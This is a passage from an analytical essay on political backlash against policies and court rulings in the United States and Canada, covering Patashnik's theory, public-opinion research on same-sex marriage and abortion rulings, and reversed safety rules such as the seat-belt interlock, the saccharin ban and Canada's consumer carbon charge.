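Patashnik (2022) thinks backlash has spread because the parties have moved further apart, social change has unsettled some Americans, and the federal government now acts in many more areas of life. His paper, *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, supports this with 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy that used the word "backlash" between 1960 and 2019. The number of articles peaked at 171 in 1964. Most of those from the 1960s concerned civil rights, but by the 2010s they also covered subjects such as health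 care, trade and immigration. The count shows which disputes journalists called a backlash, so part of the spread may reflect a change in how they used the word.

### Expected backlashes that did not come

Patashnik's *Countermobilization* also examines three American cases without a backlash: the air traffic controllers, the savings and loan crisis, and welfare benefits for people convicted of drug felonies.

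Air traffic controllers had a strong motive to oppose President Reagan after he fired more than 11,000 of them for striking in 1981 and banned the government from ever rehiring them. But 59 percent of Americans approved of his handling of the dispute, according to History News Network's *In Showdown with Air Traffic Controllers, the Public Sided with Reagan*, so few politicians had much to gain from taking the controllers' side.

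Patashnik's theory also suggests explanations for the other two cases. When the government rescued depositors at failed savings and loan associations, banks that specialised in mortgages, it spread the cost across all taxpayers, so no group lost enough to organise. The welfare case is more surprising, because Patashnik lists help for people seen as undeserving among the motives for backlash. Presumably the sums were too small for most voters to notice, and no strong organisation took up the issue.

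A rule can even weaken its opponents. *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon* studied American state laws, promoted by conservative networks, that restricted public-sector unions. It found large and lasting falls in union membership and revenue, and public employees also became less active in politics. These workers had a clear motive to oppose the laws, but the laws had reduced their means of doing so.

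Climate policy offers a comparison in which opponents' means and opportunities stayed much the same. During Obama's presidency, Democrats proposed a cap-and-trade system, in which companies would buy and sell permits to emit greenhouse gases. Oil companies saw a threat to their profits, and voters feared higher electricity prices. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 instead subsidised clean energy. It had provoked little public resistance by January 2024, when Patashnik told Trending Globally that this was because it used "carrots rather than sticks". But a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of the subsidies in July 2025, despite the lack of public backlash.

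### Is every fight over a policy a backlash?

SoRelle (2025), in a review of *Countermobilization*, found the case studies convincing but questioned how much Patashnik counts as backlash. Patashnik includes patients angry about the cost of managed-care insurance and interest groups trying to avoid losing money. Political scientists already expected people with a lot at stake to fight hard. SoRelle suggests reserving the word "backlash" for reactions to a real or perceived loss of status. *Backlash Against Rights* found a related problem in research on law, where scholars had treated backlash as a leftover category.

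SoRelle's narrower definition of backlash would exclude a technology company that lobbies against an expensive safety rule, although such a company may be the rule's most dangerous opponent. But she is right that this opposition differs from that of people who feel insulted by a rule. The company may settle for a cheaper rule, while people who feel insulted probably will not. Both are countermobilization, whether or not they count as backlash.

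The opposing party may attack a law whatever it contains, in which case careful design would give lawmakers less control over backlash than Patashnik hopes.

The theory is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. After a backlash, a historian can nearly always find a motive, some means and an opportunity. If there was no backlash, the historian can conclude that one of the three was missing. A fair test would measure all three before a rule takes effect and then check whether they predicted the outcome.

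### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

Suppose a safety rule costs five firms $100 million each and benefits 100 million people by $20 each. (The figures are invented.) The total cost is $500 million and the total benefit is $2 billion, so the rule makes the country $1.5 billion better off.

Suppose a campaign to repeal the rule costs $20 million. If the firms split the cost, each pays $4 million to try to save $100 million. The campaign is worth the money if it raises the chance of repeal by more than four percentage points. One firm could sensibly pay for the whole campaign if it expected the campaign to raise the chance by more than 20 points.

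A $20 million campaign to defend the rule would cost each beneficiary 20 cents. It would be worth the money if it lowered the chance of repeal by more than one percentage point, since 1 percent of $20 is 20 cents. As a group, the public therefore has a better reason to pay than the firms do. But one person's 20 cents won't change the result, and she keeps her $20 if other people pay, so she has little reason to contribute. Collecting 20 cents from each of 100 million people would also be very hard, while the five firms can meet in one room and will notice if one of them doesn't pay.

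This is close to the combination that Patashnik and Kent Weaver warn policymakers about, in which benefits are spread thinly and each person or firm that bears the losses loses a lot in the short term. Interest groups also notice costs buried in regulations or tax law, which most voters never read about. For these reasons, Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, polls taken when a law passes are a poor guide to whether it will last, and the support of organised groups matters more.

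The arithmetic leaves out several things that can help a rule survive. People join campaigns out of conviction as well as for money, and an advocacy group or an ambitious politician may speak for the 100 million people. The firms' interests can also change. If most of the $100 million is one-time spending on equipment and staff, repealing the rule afterward will save the firms very little. A firm that has already complied may even want to keep the rule so that new competitors have to pay too.

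### Loss, status and party

People usually mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining something of equal value, which psychologists call loss aversion. A rule that takes away one thing and provides a better one can therefore make people angry, especially if the loss comes first. The Affordable Care Act had this problem. Some people lost their insurance plans early on, but several of the main benefits took three or four years to arrive.

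Loss aversion can protect a rule once people have benefited from it. After millions of people had gained insurance through the Affordable Care Act, repeal would have taken that insurance away, and Republican attempts to repeal the law provoked their own backlash. A rule is therefore most vulnerable when people have felt its losses but not yet its gains.

Other opponents have no money at stake. *Limiting Policy Backlash* (Patashnik, 2019) separates material losses from the belief that a policy fails to respect a group's values or standing in society. SoRelle's clearest example is North Carolina, where conservatives fought legal protections for transgender people. These opponents lost no money or benefits but felt they were losing status, so compensation would not have helped.

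This kind of opposition can also move to another issue. Vesla Weaver, who studies race and criminal justice, argues that politicians who had lost the fight against civil rights laws in the 1960s took up crime as an issue and linked it to racial unrest. She calls this "frontlash". Someone who counted only attacks on the civil rights laws would miss this shift.

Political parties can spread opposition to people the rule barely affects. Most voters know little about most laws, so they look to the politicians they trust. Patashnik says that once people see a law as belonging to one party, the other party's politicians find it hard to support, even if some of them once liked the idea. He cites research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law passed by the whole majority party and nobody else than one backed by half of each party. This does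 not prove that party labels cause repeal, because laws passed by one party alone may also be more extreme.

### When the winners go home

A rule can become weaker even if it gains no new opponents. The groups that campaigned for it may lose their donors and move on, while the groups that campaigned against it keep their staff and lawyers. Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer have noted that coalitions often fall apart after they win. The next decisions concern budgets, technical standards and court cases, which are hard to get volunteers excited about. Patashnik says that in the environmental field, the real defeat often comes after a law has passed.

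Partial success can have a similar effect. Andrea Campbell, who studies American social policy, describes how "half solutions" demobilise people. In the 1960s, Congress extended health insurance to older people and many of the poor, two of the groups that private insurers served worst, which weakened the pressure to cover everyone else.

### The public as a thermostat

A fall in public demand for new rules can look like a backlash when it is really a sign of satisfaction. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. His model is

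R = P* − P

where R is the public's demand for more policy, P* is the level of policy it prefers, and P is the level it has. If P rises and P* stays the same, R falls by the same amount. R can also change because P* does. A disaster, for example, might make people want stricter safety rules than before.

Wlezien tested the model on American government spending from 1977 to 1991. Surveys had asked people whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount in various areas. He calculated net support for more spending by subtracting the percentage who answered "too much" from the percentage who answered "too little", then compared changes in net support with changes in the budget. When Congress raised the defence budget by 1 percent after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by about 2.7 percentage points. He allowed for changes in how much Americans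 disliked the Soviet Union, which affected how much defence they wanted.

The response was much weaker for social spending. A 1 percent rise in the combined budget for cities, education, the environment, health and welfare lowered net support by only 0.18 points. When Wlezien looked at the five budgets separately, only welfare spending had a statistically significant effect. He thinks people heard a lot about the defence budget but had only a general impression of social spending. Stuart Soroka, who later worked with him, said in the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left* that it is a mystery how a public with so little political knowledge can respond so sensibly.

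Most safety regulations get far less attention than the defence budget, so the public may not respond to any one of them. People could still respond to a general impression that the government has "done something" about a problem.

Demand for further rules can disappear while support for the existing rule holds. In an example with invented figures, there are 100 voters, and a new rule raises the law's strictness from 2 to 6 on a scale of 0 to 10.

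| Level the voters prefer | Number of voters | What they want when the law is at 2 | What they want when the law is at 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | Less | Less |
| 3 | 20 | More | Less |
| 6 | 40 | More | No change |
| 7 | 20 | More | More |
| 9 | 10 | More | More |

The voter in the middle prefers level 6, so P* is 6. Before the new rule, R = 6 − 2 = 4, with 90 voters wanting more regulation and 10 wanting less. Afterwards, R = 6 − 6 = 0, with 30 wanting more and 30 wanting less. A newspaper could truthfully report that the share of voters who want more regulation has fallen from 90 percent to 30 percent.

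But nobody has changed their mind. If each voter prefers whichever level is closer to their own, 70 of the 100 would rather have level 6 than level 2, as they did before the rule passed. If the legislature had chosen level 8 instead, 90 voters would want the law loosened, but the same 70 would still prefer it to the old one. So a majority can want a rule loosened without wanting it repealed.

A real backlash would change voters' preferences. Suppose the 40 voters in the middle row disliked living under the level 6 rule so much that they now preferred level 3. P* would fall to 3, R would be 3 − 6 = −3, and only 30 voters would want to keep the new rule rather than go back to level 2. Demand for more regulation falls in both cases, so to tell them apart, a pollster also has to ask whether people want to keep the current rule.

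### What each mechanism predicts

These mechanisms lead to different expectations about who will oppose a rule, and when.

| Mechanism | What we should see if it is at work | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concentrated costs | The firms that pay most lobby and sue hardest, while public opinion barely moves | Firms with little at stake lead the fight |
| Loss aversion | Opposition is strongest among people who lose, or expect to lose, something they already have, and it weakens as benefits arrive | People with nothing to lose are just as hostile |
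| Threatened identity | People who bear no cost object, and cheaper or milder terms do not satisfy them | Opposition fades after compensation or an exemption |
| Party cues | Opinion splits by party after leaders take sides, and repeal attempts follow a change of government | Supporters of both parties react alike |
| Demobilised winners | Supporters' donations and lobbying fall after the rule passes, and opponents weaken it without gaining strength | Supporters stay active, and the rule weakens anyway |
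| Thermostat | Demand for further rules falls, most people who wanted the rule still want to keep it, and demand rises again if the government weakens it | Support for keeping the rule falls as well |

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, so a pattern that fits one of them is weak evidence unless researchers also check the others. With the Affordable Care Act, for example, they could compare Republicans who lost an insurance plan with Republicans who did not. If both groups turned against the law equally, party cues would explain their opposition better than personal loss would. If those who lost a plan were much angrier, loss aversion probably contributed too.

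## Do court victories cause backlash?

Many American lawyers believe that a win in court provokes more hostility than the same win in a legislature. Federal judges are not elected, and Congress cannot reverse their constitutional rulings by passing an ordinary law. According to the backlash thesis, a ruling can make the losers so angry that the winning side ends up worse off than if it had never sued.

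Fear of backlash has affected how lawyers argue. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the US Supreme Court established a right to same-sex marriage nationwide. An obvious precedent was *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion. But Franklin (2016) points out that the couples who sued and the justices in the majority avoided citing it because of its reputation for causing backlash, and that only the dissenters cited it.

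The evidence supports a weaker version of the backlash thesis. Rulings have helped organised opponents raise money, pass laws and win elections, but most studies find the rulings did not turn the public against the winning side. *Dobbs*, the 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion, did provoke a mass reaction.

### From a ruling to a setback

The backlash thesis has four steps. A court moves ahead of public opinion. The losers react more angrily than they would if a legislature had beaten them. They organise, win elections and pass laws of their own. The cause that won in court then ends up further from its goal than it would have been without the ruling.

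Sceptics about courts draw much of their case from *The Hollow Hope* (1991) by the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg. He argued that judges can rarely produce social reform by themselves, because they have no money or police and depend on politicians to carry out their rulings. Ten years after *Brown v. Board of Education*, only about one Black child in a hundred in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. The share rose quickly only after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and federal officials could withhold money from segregated schools.

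According to Legal History Blog (2013), the legal historian Michael Klarman argues that court decisions meant to advance a cause often create new obstacles to it. A post on the law blog Balkinization (2008) gives some of the usual examples. After the Supreme Court threatened to end the death penalty in 1972, thirty-five states passed new death penalty laws within four years. In *Goodridge v. Department of Public Health* (2003), the highest court in Massachusetts found a right to same-sex marriage in the state's constitution. More than twenty states then wrote bans into their own constitutions, and the issue may have won Ohio, and with it the presidency, for George W. Bush in 2004.

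In each of these examples, opposition followed a ruling, but that doesn't show how much of it the ruling caused. In *Elite Mobilization*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020) describe how leaders of the Christian right met in June 2003, five months before *Goodridge*, and formed a coalition to campaign against same-sex marriage. The coalition wanted a federal constitutional amendment and bans on the ballot in thirteen states. It had this plan before *Goodridge*, though the ruling probably made it much easier to win support for the plan.

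*Brown* is a better example of a court moving ahead of opinion. In *Brown and Lawrence (and Goodridge)*, Klarman (2005) uses the justices' private papers to show that even they were unsure about it. Justice William O. Douglas recalled that a vote in December 1952 would have gone five to four for allowing segregated schools, which twenty-one states still had. Several justices would have preferred Congress to act.

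After the ruling, white Southern politicians competed to show how hard they would fight desegregation. But according to a review in The American Prospect, Klarman thinks this extremism was probably necessary for the civil rights laws of the 1960s, because it made Northern supporters of those laws as committed as the segregationists. If he is right, the backlash helped desegregation, and the last step of the thesis fails in its best-known case.

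Klarman also concedes that court rulings may not provoke more backlash than legislation does. He thinks the reaction would probably have been similar in scope if the Massachusetts legislature, rather than the state's highest court, had legalised same-sex marriage in 2003. The New York Review of Books notes in its review of his book that Maine's legislature legalised it in 2009 and voters overturned the law the same year. Maine's voters legalised same-sex marriage themselves in 2012.

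### Abortion politics before *Roe*

Most people who warn of backlash have *Roe* in mind. In a 2009 survey, 84 percent of the Americans who said they could name a Supreme Court case mentioned *Roe*, and only 9 percent mentioned *Brown*. Greenhouse and Siegel (2011) cite this survey in *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade*, then ask what abortion politics looked like before the Court got involved.

They found that the conflict had already started. In the 1960s some states began to allow abortion in limited circumstances, and the Catholic Church campaigned hard against them. By the early 1970s reform had stalled. No state voted to repeal its criminal abortion law between 1971 and 1973, and opponents in Michigan defeated a referendum to loosen the state's law, despite broad public support for the change.

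The political parties had also begun to use the issue. In a Gallup poll from the summer of 1972, 64 percent of Americans agreed that a woman and her doctor should make the decision alone. Republicans were more likely to agree (68 percent) than Democrats (59 percent). Yet Republican strategists were already encouraging President Nixon to attack abortion. They hoped to win Catholic voters away from the Democrats and to make his opponent, George McGovern, look like a radical.

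The Watergate scandal interrupted this strategy, and Republicans resumed it only in the late 1970s. Republican opposition to abortion did not exceed Democratic opposition until the late 1980s. That delay of some fifteen years after *Roe* suggests that the ruling did not split the parties by itself.

Greenhouse and Siegel argue that churches and parties had their own reasons to fight over abortion, with or without a ruling. They don't claim that the conflict before *Roe* caused the conflict after it. The law professor Randy Beck accepts that there was conflict before *Roe* but thinks the Court made it worse by going too far. According to University Faculty for Life, an association of academics who oppose abortion, he shows that each draft of the opinion was broader than the last, until the opinion barred states from protecting a foetus at any time before it could survive outside the womb.

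Beck could be right that a narrower ruling would have caused less backlash. *Roe* struck down laws in most of the country at once, which gave opponents in every state the same target. But we can't test whether a narrower ruling would have gone better, and the Catholic Church had fought modest reforms too.

Some progressive lawyers concluded that courts should rule narrowly and avoid offending anyone. Post and Siegel disagree in *Roe Rage*. They think backlash can be a healthy form of constitutional engagement, because people who fight over what the Constitution means still regard it as theirs, and their arguments help shape how later judges interpret it.

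This is more convincing for some kinds of opposition than for others. Someone who campaigns for a constitutional amendment, or for a president who will appoint different judges, still accepts that the Court's rulings are binding until somebody lawfully changes them. The governor of Arkansas did not accept this in 1957, when he used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school. Even lawful opposition can harm the people whose rights are in dispute. Same-sex couples in many of the states that passed bans after *Goodridge* had to wait a decade or more to marry.

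### Do rulings change public opinion?

Researchers can test directly whether court rulings cause more anger than laws. In *Judicial Backlash or Just Backlash*, Fontana and Braman (2012) ran an experiment with 2,000 American adults just before the 2010 congressional elections. Some people read an invented news story in which the Supreme Court established a right to same-sex marriage, and others read that Congress had done so. Two more groups read similar stories about a right to carry a concealed weapon. A control group read no story.

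Average support for same-sex marriage and for concealed weapons did not detectably change in any group. But people with opposing values moved further apart, and more so after a Court ruling than after an act of Congress. So there was some truth in the idea that courts are more divisive.

People also adjusted their views of who should decide. Those with egalitarian values thought the Court more competent when it, rather than Congress, had delivered same-sex marriage. Those with more hierarchical and individualist values did the same when the Court had delivered gun rights. People who knew more about politics shifted their views more. Complaints about unelected judges may therefore often stem from dislike of the result.

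The effects on voting only partly fit the idea of backlash. After the Court's ruling for same-sex marriage, an estimated 75 percent of hierarchical individualists said they were very likely to vote, compared with 66 percent in the control group. Among egalitarians it was 48 percent, compared with 59 percent. Backlash could explain this, since the losing side was more likely to plan to vote and the winning side less likely. But the stories about gun rights had a similar effect, even though the hierarchical individualists had won in those. Fontana and Braman had no theory that predicted this and were wary of inventing one afterwards.

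Bishin, Hayes and colleagues looked for backlash among the people most likely to show it in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015). They defined opinion backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion after an event that threatens the status quo. For the experiment, they recruited 2,402 people through a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one of four invented stories: a court legalising same-sex marriage in Oregon, the state legislature doing so, a gay pride parade, or, for comparison, a story about gun control.

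None of the stories about gay rights made people less supportive of same-sex marriage or colder towards gay people, and none made opponents care more about the issue. This was also true of evangelical Christians and of people who strongly favoured social hierarchy.

Participants might not have cared about an invented story. But in June 2013, the Supreme Court announced two real rulings in favour of same-sex marriage on the same day. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) surveyed a new group of people in the days that followed and report that opinions were no more hostile than before, despite massive news coverage.

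The weak point of the 2013 comparison is that its surveys were only 41 days apart, which Guerra Ochoa (2022) argues in *Are all same-sex marriage rights created equal* is too short a period to test for a lasting shift. Flores and Barclay, in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, covered a somewhat longer period by using a survey of the same people in 2012 and 2013. They found very little sign of backlash, and hostility to gay people fell most in states that had introduced same-sex marriage between the two surveys.

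Some older studies found a drop in support for gay rights after court rulings. In *Elite Mobilization*, Bishin and colleagues cite research showing that Americans became less willing to say that gay relationships should be legal after *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 ruling that struck down laws against gay sex. Support also fell after *Goodridge*. But it had fallen after *Bowers v. Hardwick* in 1986 too, when the Court upheld such a law, and a backlash against that ruling would have raised support. The drops after *Lawrence* and *Goodridge* were also temporary, and support went on to rise for years.

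### Six donors in Iowa

If public opinion did not turn, the bans and the lost elections still need an explanation. The clearest evidence comes from Iowa, where the state supreme court legalised same-sex marriage in April 2009. Only about 27 percent of Iowans agreed with the decision. In November 2010, three of the justices faced a retention election, in which voters decide whether a judge keeps the job. All three lost, which had never happened in the 48 years Iowa had held these elections, and newspapers called it a backlash.

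Bishin and colleagues compared donations to the campaign against the justices with donations to two candidates who challenged sitting politicians in Iowa the same year. They reasoned that an angry public would give many small donations, mostly from within Iowa, while a campaign led by national organisations would depend on a few large ones from elsewhere.

| Campaign in Iowa, 2010 | Donors | Average donation | Share of money from Iowa |
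| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against the three justices | 6 | About $165,000 | 1% |
| Terry Branstad, for governor | 13,995 | $630 | 75.5% |
| Roxanne Conlin, for US senator | 1,623 | $2,251 | 59.6% |

The campaign also started late. Bob Vander Plaats launched it sixteen months after the ruling, when he had just lost the Republican primary for governor. Activists got more than 100 pastors to speak against the justices on the three Sundays before the vote. They also reminded supporters to turn over the ballot, because the judges' names were on the back.

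This worked very well. About 39 percent of the people who voted for governor in 2002 skipped the question about Justice Michael Streit, but only about 13 percent did in 2010. The share fell most in counties with many evangelical Christians.

The six donors needed the votes of hundreds of thousands of ordinary Iowans to remove the three justices. These voters did not need to change their minds, because most Iowans had opposed same-sex marriage before the ruling. Support for it rose from 26.8 percent before the ruling to 28.7 percent soon afterwards and about 36 percent by March 2011. In 2012, opponents tried to remove a fourth justice, David Wiggins, but he kept his seat with 54.5 percent of the vote.

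Bishin and colleagues call this elite-led mobilization. County results cannot show how any individual voted, so the evidence about voters is weaker than the evidence about donors. Still, the polls and donations don't fit Iowa's reputation as a textbook case of the public turning against its judges.

### Opinions and perceived norms

A ruling may change what people think others believe, even if it doesn't change their own opinions. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested this in an experiment before the *Obergefell* ruling. People who read that the Court was likely to decide in favour of same-sex marriage became more likely to think that other Americans supported it, and somewhat more supportive themselves.

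Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the real decision (*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*). After the ruling, people perceived more public support for same-sex marriage, but this time their own attitudes stayed the same. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports that this happened among both liberals and conservatives.

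This is a modest benefit for the winning side, since opponents who think they are outnumbered may see less point in fighting. But it also makes backlash harder to study with surveys, because some people may hide their hostility from the interviewer if a ruling makes it seem less acceptable.

### Imposed and local change

Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues used a measure that is harder to fake. The research website Project Implicit times how quickly people match gay and straight people with positive and negative words, and also asks them directly about their feelings. The researchers had about a million responses collected over twelve years and knew where each person lived.

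Bias against gay people had been falling or steady before states legalised same-sex marriage. In the 35 states that legalised it before *Obergefell*, bias fell about twice as fast after legalisation, according to McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019). In the 15 states where it became legal only because of *Obergefell*, bias rose immediately after the ruling. That rise is some of the best evidence of a mass backlash against a court victory.

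The comparison is between 35 states that legalised same-sex marriage earlier and 15 that the Supreme Court overruled. It does not show that courts are worse than legislatures, because several of the 35, including Massachusetts and Iowa, had legalised it through their own courts. The two groups also already differed. The 15 states had held out longest, so they probably contained more people who objected strongly. Hehman suggests that support there had not yet reached the point at which a majority would accept the change. He also warns that attitudes may have led to the laws as well as the other way round.

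Guerra Ochoa used Google searches for an anti-gay slur to compare the effects of courts and legislatures. He reports that these searches were 35 percent higher after courts legalised same-sex marriage and 25 percent lower after legislatures did. But the study is unpublished, and he did not test whether the timing of legalisation was independent of public opinion. A legislature usually acts when many voters already agree with it, so hostility might have fallen in those states anyway. Fontana and Braman avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to read about either the Court or Congress, and found no difference in average support.

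There is therefore better evidence that local and imposed change differ in their effects than that legislatures and courts do. But this evidence concerns the places where opposition was already strongest, and the rise in bias may not have lasted. Klarman, the scholar most closely associated with the backlash thesis, predicted in *A gay marriage backlash?* (2013) that a national ruling would draw loud criticism and then fade as an issue. He argued that state officials would have no way around it and that it would change very little in opponents' daily lives.

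### *Dobbs* and the loss of a right

*Dobbs* allowed states to ban abortion, which opponents of abortion had sought for almost fifty years, and more than a dozen states soon banned nearly all abortions. This time the losing side wanted to keep a right that had existed since 1973, so loss aversion would predict a stronger reaction than the one to *Obergefell*.

The first test came in Kansas less than six weeks later. In 2019 the state's supreme court had ruled that the Kansas constitution protected abortion, and legislators responded by proposing an amendment to remove that protection. In August 2022, voters in this conservative state rejected the amendment by 59 to 41 percent. The abortion-rights side also won every state ballot measure on abortion that November, and Democrats gained a seat in the Senate, although past elections suggested they would lose badly. Ohio voters added a right to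 abortion to their constitution in 2023.

The results were more mixed in November 2024, when the abortion-rights side won in seven of ten states. In Florida it got 57 percent of the vote but needed 60. In several states with strict bans, including Texas, citizens cannot put a measure on the ballot by petition, so people angry about *Dobbs* had no direct way to overturn the ban. So the ruling provoked a mass reaction but still gave abortion's opponents much of what they wanted.

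Opinions about abortion itself hardly changed after *Dobbs*. The Pew Research Center found that 61 percent of Americans wanted it legal in all or most cases in March 2022, and 63 percent in April 2024. This fits the argument in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* that major rulings change people's sense of the norm more than their own opinions. *Dobbs* did change how much people cared about abortion and how they voted, but this reaction would barely count as opinion backlash under Bishin and colleagues' definition. It was also not purely spontaneous, since national groups and wealthy donors helped pay for many of the ballot campaigns.

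The Court also lost support. Gibson found a fall right after the decision, and Gallup's yearly polls give some idea of whether it lasted. The share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the Court fell from 36 percent in 2021 to 25 percent in June 2022, and was still only 30 percent in 2024. But Gallup finished the 2022 poll a few days before the ruling. Some people may have been reacting to the draft leaked in May, while others may have been unhappy with the Court for different reasons.

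Organised backlash, in which campaigners use a ruling to mobilise people who already disagree with it, has the most evidence behind it. Their success seems to depend heavily on how many such people there are. In both Iowa and Kansas, campaigners asked voters to strike back at a state supreme court. They won in Iowa, where most people had opposed same-sex marriage all along, and lost in Kansas, where most voters did not want to give up the right to abortion.

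## Which safety and environmental rules were undone after they passed, and which lasted?

Governments have dropped safety and environmental rules within a year or two of adopting them, even though few people feel as strongly about seat belts or sweeteners as they do about abortion. Other rules became uncontroversial after most of the public opposed them at first. Nearly all of the rules below imposed burdens that people noticed. The two that lasted best, Stockholm's congestion charge and Ireland's smoking ban, also brought a benefit that people noticed quickly.

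### The seat-belt interlock

US regulators mainly wanted airbags or self-fastening belts. According to the Transportation Research Board, they required the ignition interlock as an interim measure until those systems were ready. The interlock became more important than they had planned after a federal court threw out most of the rule on automatic protection in 1972 because the crash test was not objective enough. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* explains that this objection did not affect the interlock, so carmakers installed it in their 1974 models.

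Interlocks inconvenienced drivers every time they started the car, even if they only wanted to let the engine idle. Supporters thought interlocks might save ten thousand lives a year, but a driver would notice the benefit only in a crash.

The opposition came largely from individual motorists. Time's news report *SAFETY* (1974) says the House voted 339 to 49 against the interlock after members received many angry letters from constituents. But Mother Jones (1977) reported that some congressional staff said Ford had written the amendment. The staff were anonymous, and even if they were right, Ford's lobbying would not explain the letters.

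The repeal also made it harder to require airbags. The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), a file of advice to President Ford, shows that the new law gave Congress 60 days to veto any future requirement for automatic protection. The Department of Transportation advised him to sign anyway because it thought this was the best compromise available. The U.S. Code's *Title 49, §30124* still bars regulators from requiring an interlock.

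Americans later accepted compulsory seat belts. In 1984 a new federal rule required automatic protection in cars, but the requirement would be dropped if states covering two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws. Carmakers then lobbied hard for such laws, and by 1992 forty-two states had them. Belt use rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 62 percent in 1992.

The Transportation Research Board concluded that the public was unprepared for the interlock and that regulators had not tested it properly on the road. Mashaw and Harfst describe a longer-lasting effect, in which the regulator largely stopped forcing new technology on carmakers. It turned to recalls, and later to rules requiring equipment that manufacturers were already installing. The interlock was only part of the reason. The agency had also lost six of the ten court cases over its rules in its first decade.

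### The saccharin ban

In March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban nearly all uses of saccharin, an artificial sweetener. Canadian researchers had found that it caused bladder cancer in rats, and a 1958 law, the Delaney clause, prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals. The law did not let the agency weigh the risk against the benefits.

A saccharin ban would have hurt dieters, diabetics and the companies that sold diet drinks. Saccharin was the only low-calorie sweetener left on the American market, because the FDA had banned cyclamate in 1969. *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney* (Park, 1977) cites the agency's estimate that saccharin could cause 1,200 cases of bladder cancer a year. But nobody could know whether they would be one of the people the ban saved. Supporters of the ban complained that FDA officials had made the danger sound absurd by suggesting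 that a person would need to drink 800 bottles of diet soda a day.

Soft-drink makers, other diet-food companies and diabetes associations defended saccharin, and more than a hundred members of Congress soon backed bills to reverse the decision. In April the FDA offered to allow saccharin as a powder or tablet but not in prepared food and drink, according to American Heritage. This did not satisfy Congress, which in November passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977). The act barred the agency from restricting saccharin for 18 months and required a warning label. Congress kept extending the delay, and the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991.

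Cummings (1984), in *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners*, compared saccharin with cyclamate. The same agency had acted against both sweeteners because of cancer in animals, but the cyclamate ban met much milder opposition and lasted. Cummings thinks the main difference was that people could switch to saccharin in 1969, whereas in 1977 they had nothing to switch to. This gave the industry a chance to mobilise the public. The comparison is a good one, although the diet market had also grown in the meantime. (The tobacco company Philip Morris paid for the research, but Cummings says that it did not try to influence her work.)

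The cyclamate ban lasted, although the science behind it was no better than the science behind the saccharin ban. Further studies had largely cleared cyclamate by 1984, and later research also cleared saccharin. A 2025 review, *Dietary Guidance, Sensory, Health and Safety Considerations When Choosing Low and No-Calorie Sweeteners*, reports that the findings in rats do not apply to humans. The public outcry over saccharin therefore stopped a ban that would probably have protected nobody, though the protesters could not have known this.

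### Canada's consumer carbon charge

Canada's Parliament passed a national carbon pricing law in 2018. From April 2019, the federal government put a charge on fuel in provinces that had no adequate system of their own. It began at 20 Canadian dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide and was supposed to reach 170 by 2030. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in March 2021.

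Anyone who bought petrol or heated a home with gas paid the charge. The government returned the money to households through a rebate, and its budget watchdog estimated that 80 percent of households would get back more than they paid. The rebate should have created millions of supporters, but the political scientist Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues found that many people had not noticed it.

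Researchers surveyed people in five Canadian provinces up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Some provinces had the federal carbon charge and rebate, and others had their own carbon pricing. Just after the first rebates, only 55 percent of people in Ontario and 75 percent in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. People also underestimated the size of the rebate.

| Province | Average rebate people thought they had received | Actual average |
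| --- | --- | --- |
| Saskatchewan | $268 | $444 |
| Ontario | $149 | $217 |
| British Columbia (no federal rebate) | $63 | $0 |

(Amounts are in Canadian dollars.)

Support for carbon pricing barely changed in Ontario over the period and rose by five points in Saskatchewan, to 32 percent. Support depended far more on party loyalty than on the rebate. In the last survey, 81 percent of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan favoured carbon pricing, compared with 13 percent of Conservative supporters.

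Telling people the size of their rebate did not increase their support for the policy. The researchers showed a random half of their respondents in the two rebate provinces a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate on it. These people raised their estimates of the rebate, but they also became more likely to think that the charge cost them more than they got back. This effect was concentrated among Conservatives. Seeing the rebate may simply have reminded people of the tax.

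Switzerland had paid a similar rebate for more than a decade as a discount on health insurance bills, but only 12 percent of Swiss respondents knew that the money went back to the public. Telling them about the discount made them somewhat more supportive of the existing tax, but no more willing to accept an increase.

The Canadian survey ended while the charge was still low and before the government began paying the rebate directly into bank accounts four times a year in 2022, so the study can't explain what happened next. The Conservative Party campaigned to "axe the tax" while inflation was raising household bills. In October 2023 the Liberal government exempted home heating oil for three years, which undermined its argument that the charge left most families better off. Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and cut the consumer charge to zero from April 1. His party won the election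 later that month. He kept the carbon price on large industrial emitters, whose customers never saw it itemized on their bills.

### AB5 and Proposition 22

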